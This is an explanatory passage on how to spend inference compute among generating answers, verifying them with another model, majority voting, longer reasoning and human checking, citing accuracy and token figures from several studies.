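One model can generate answers and another can judge them. Zhou and colleagues found that, on fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o closed 75.7% of the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. But GPT-4o was probably much larger than either generator, so the whole system probably still needed a lot of compute even with the smaller one.

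A better test of cost is whether GPT-4o should check answers or write them. On the same problems, Zhou and colleagues measured both:

| System | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | – | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, checked by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

Using GPT-4o to verify answers rather than write them gave about the same accuracy with 60% fewer GPT-4o tokens, because its verdicts were shorter than its solutions. This could save money for someone who runs a small model and pays for a large one by the token, though the saving is smaller if the figures count only the tokens GPT-4o writes, since it also has to read each solution. Qwen3-4B alone was within two points of the other systems, so skipping the check may be the cheapest option on problems this easy.

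The best generator also depends on how hard the problem is. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, the most efficient generator was Gemma2-2B on easy problems, the 9B model on medium ones and the 27B model on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues could predict the most efficient generator by measuring how accurately the verifier judged each generator's answers on a separate set of problems.

### Choosing between candidates, verdicts and human checks

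For questions with short answers, measuring a vote's accuracy on some problems with known answers shows how much a verifier could add. In tests of reasoning about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that no verifier beat the vote once the vote was more than about 87% accurate. On a harder test, doubling the candidates from 8 to 16 left the vote's accuracy at about 59%, but the share of problems with at least one correct candidate rose from 78.8% to 82.5%. The extra compute didn't improve the vote, but a good verifier could have added over 20 points by picking correct candidates that the vote missed.

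The system could also use the budget for a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) reports that on mathematics this was more efficient than checking finished answers, even when the system checked only selected ones. A longer attempt doesn't work for every model. In *Think More or Read More?*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.9% on GSM8K with one long attempt and 93.7% with a group of shorter ones.

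More of the budget should go to verdicts when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In deep search, for example, an agent may have to look through many sources to find an answer that is quick to confirm. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that moving a substantial share of the compute from searching to verifying produced disproportionately large gains. If a test suite or proof checker gives the verdict, λ is close to zero and nearly all the budget can go to generating candidates.

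When people have to check the output, a system can save them time by declining to answer. Voting can do this by returning an answer only when the samples agree. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared voting with step-by-step verification, using Qwen3-14B. Over three runs, the verifier certified 105 answers, of which 92 (88%) were correct. Voting with eight samples used about as many output tokens. When all eight had to agree, 29 of 35 answers (83%) were correct. Under another voting rule, which required at least five readable answers, 37 of 39 (95%) were correct. These counts are too small and depend too much on the voting rule to show that either approach is more reliable.

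Human checking can cost far more than the model calls. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) therefore treats each step as a choice between generating another candidate and paying to check one already scored cheaply. On the Erdős problems, Aletheia's verifier reduced the number of answers mathematicians had to read from 700 to 212. If each reading cost $100 (an invented price), this would have saved $48,800, making the verifier worth up to about $70 per problem, less the value of any correct answers it wrongly rejected. At $1 a reading, it would have been worth at most 70 cents per problem.
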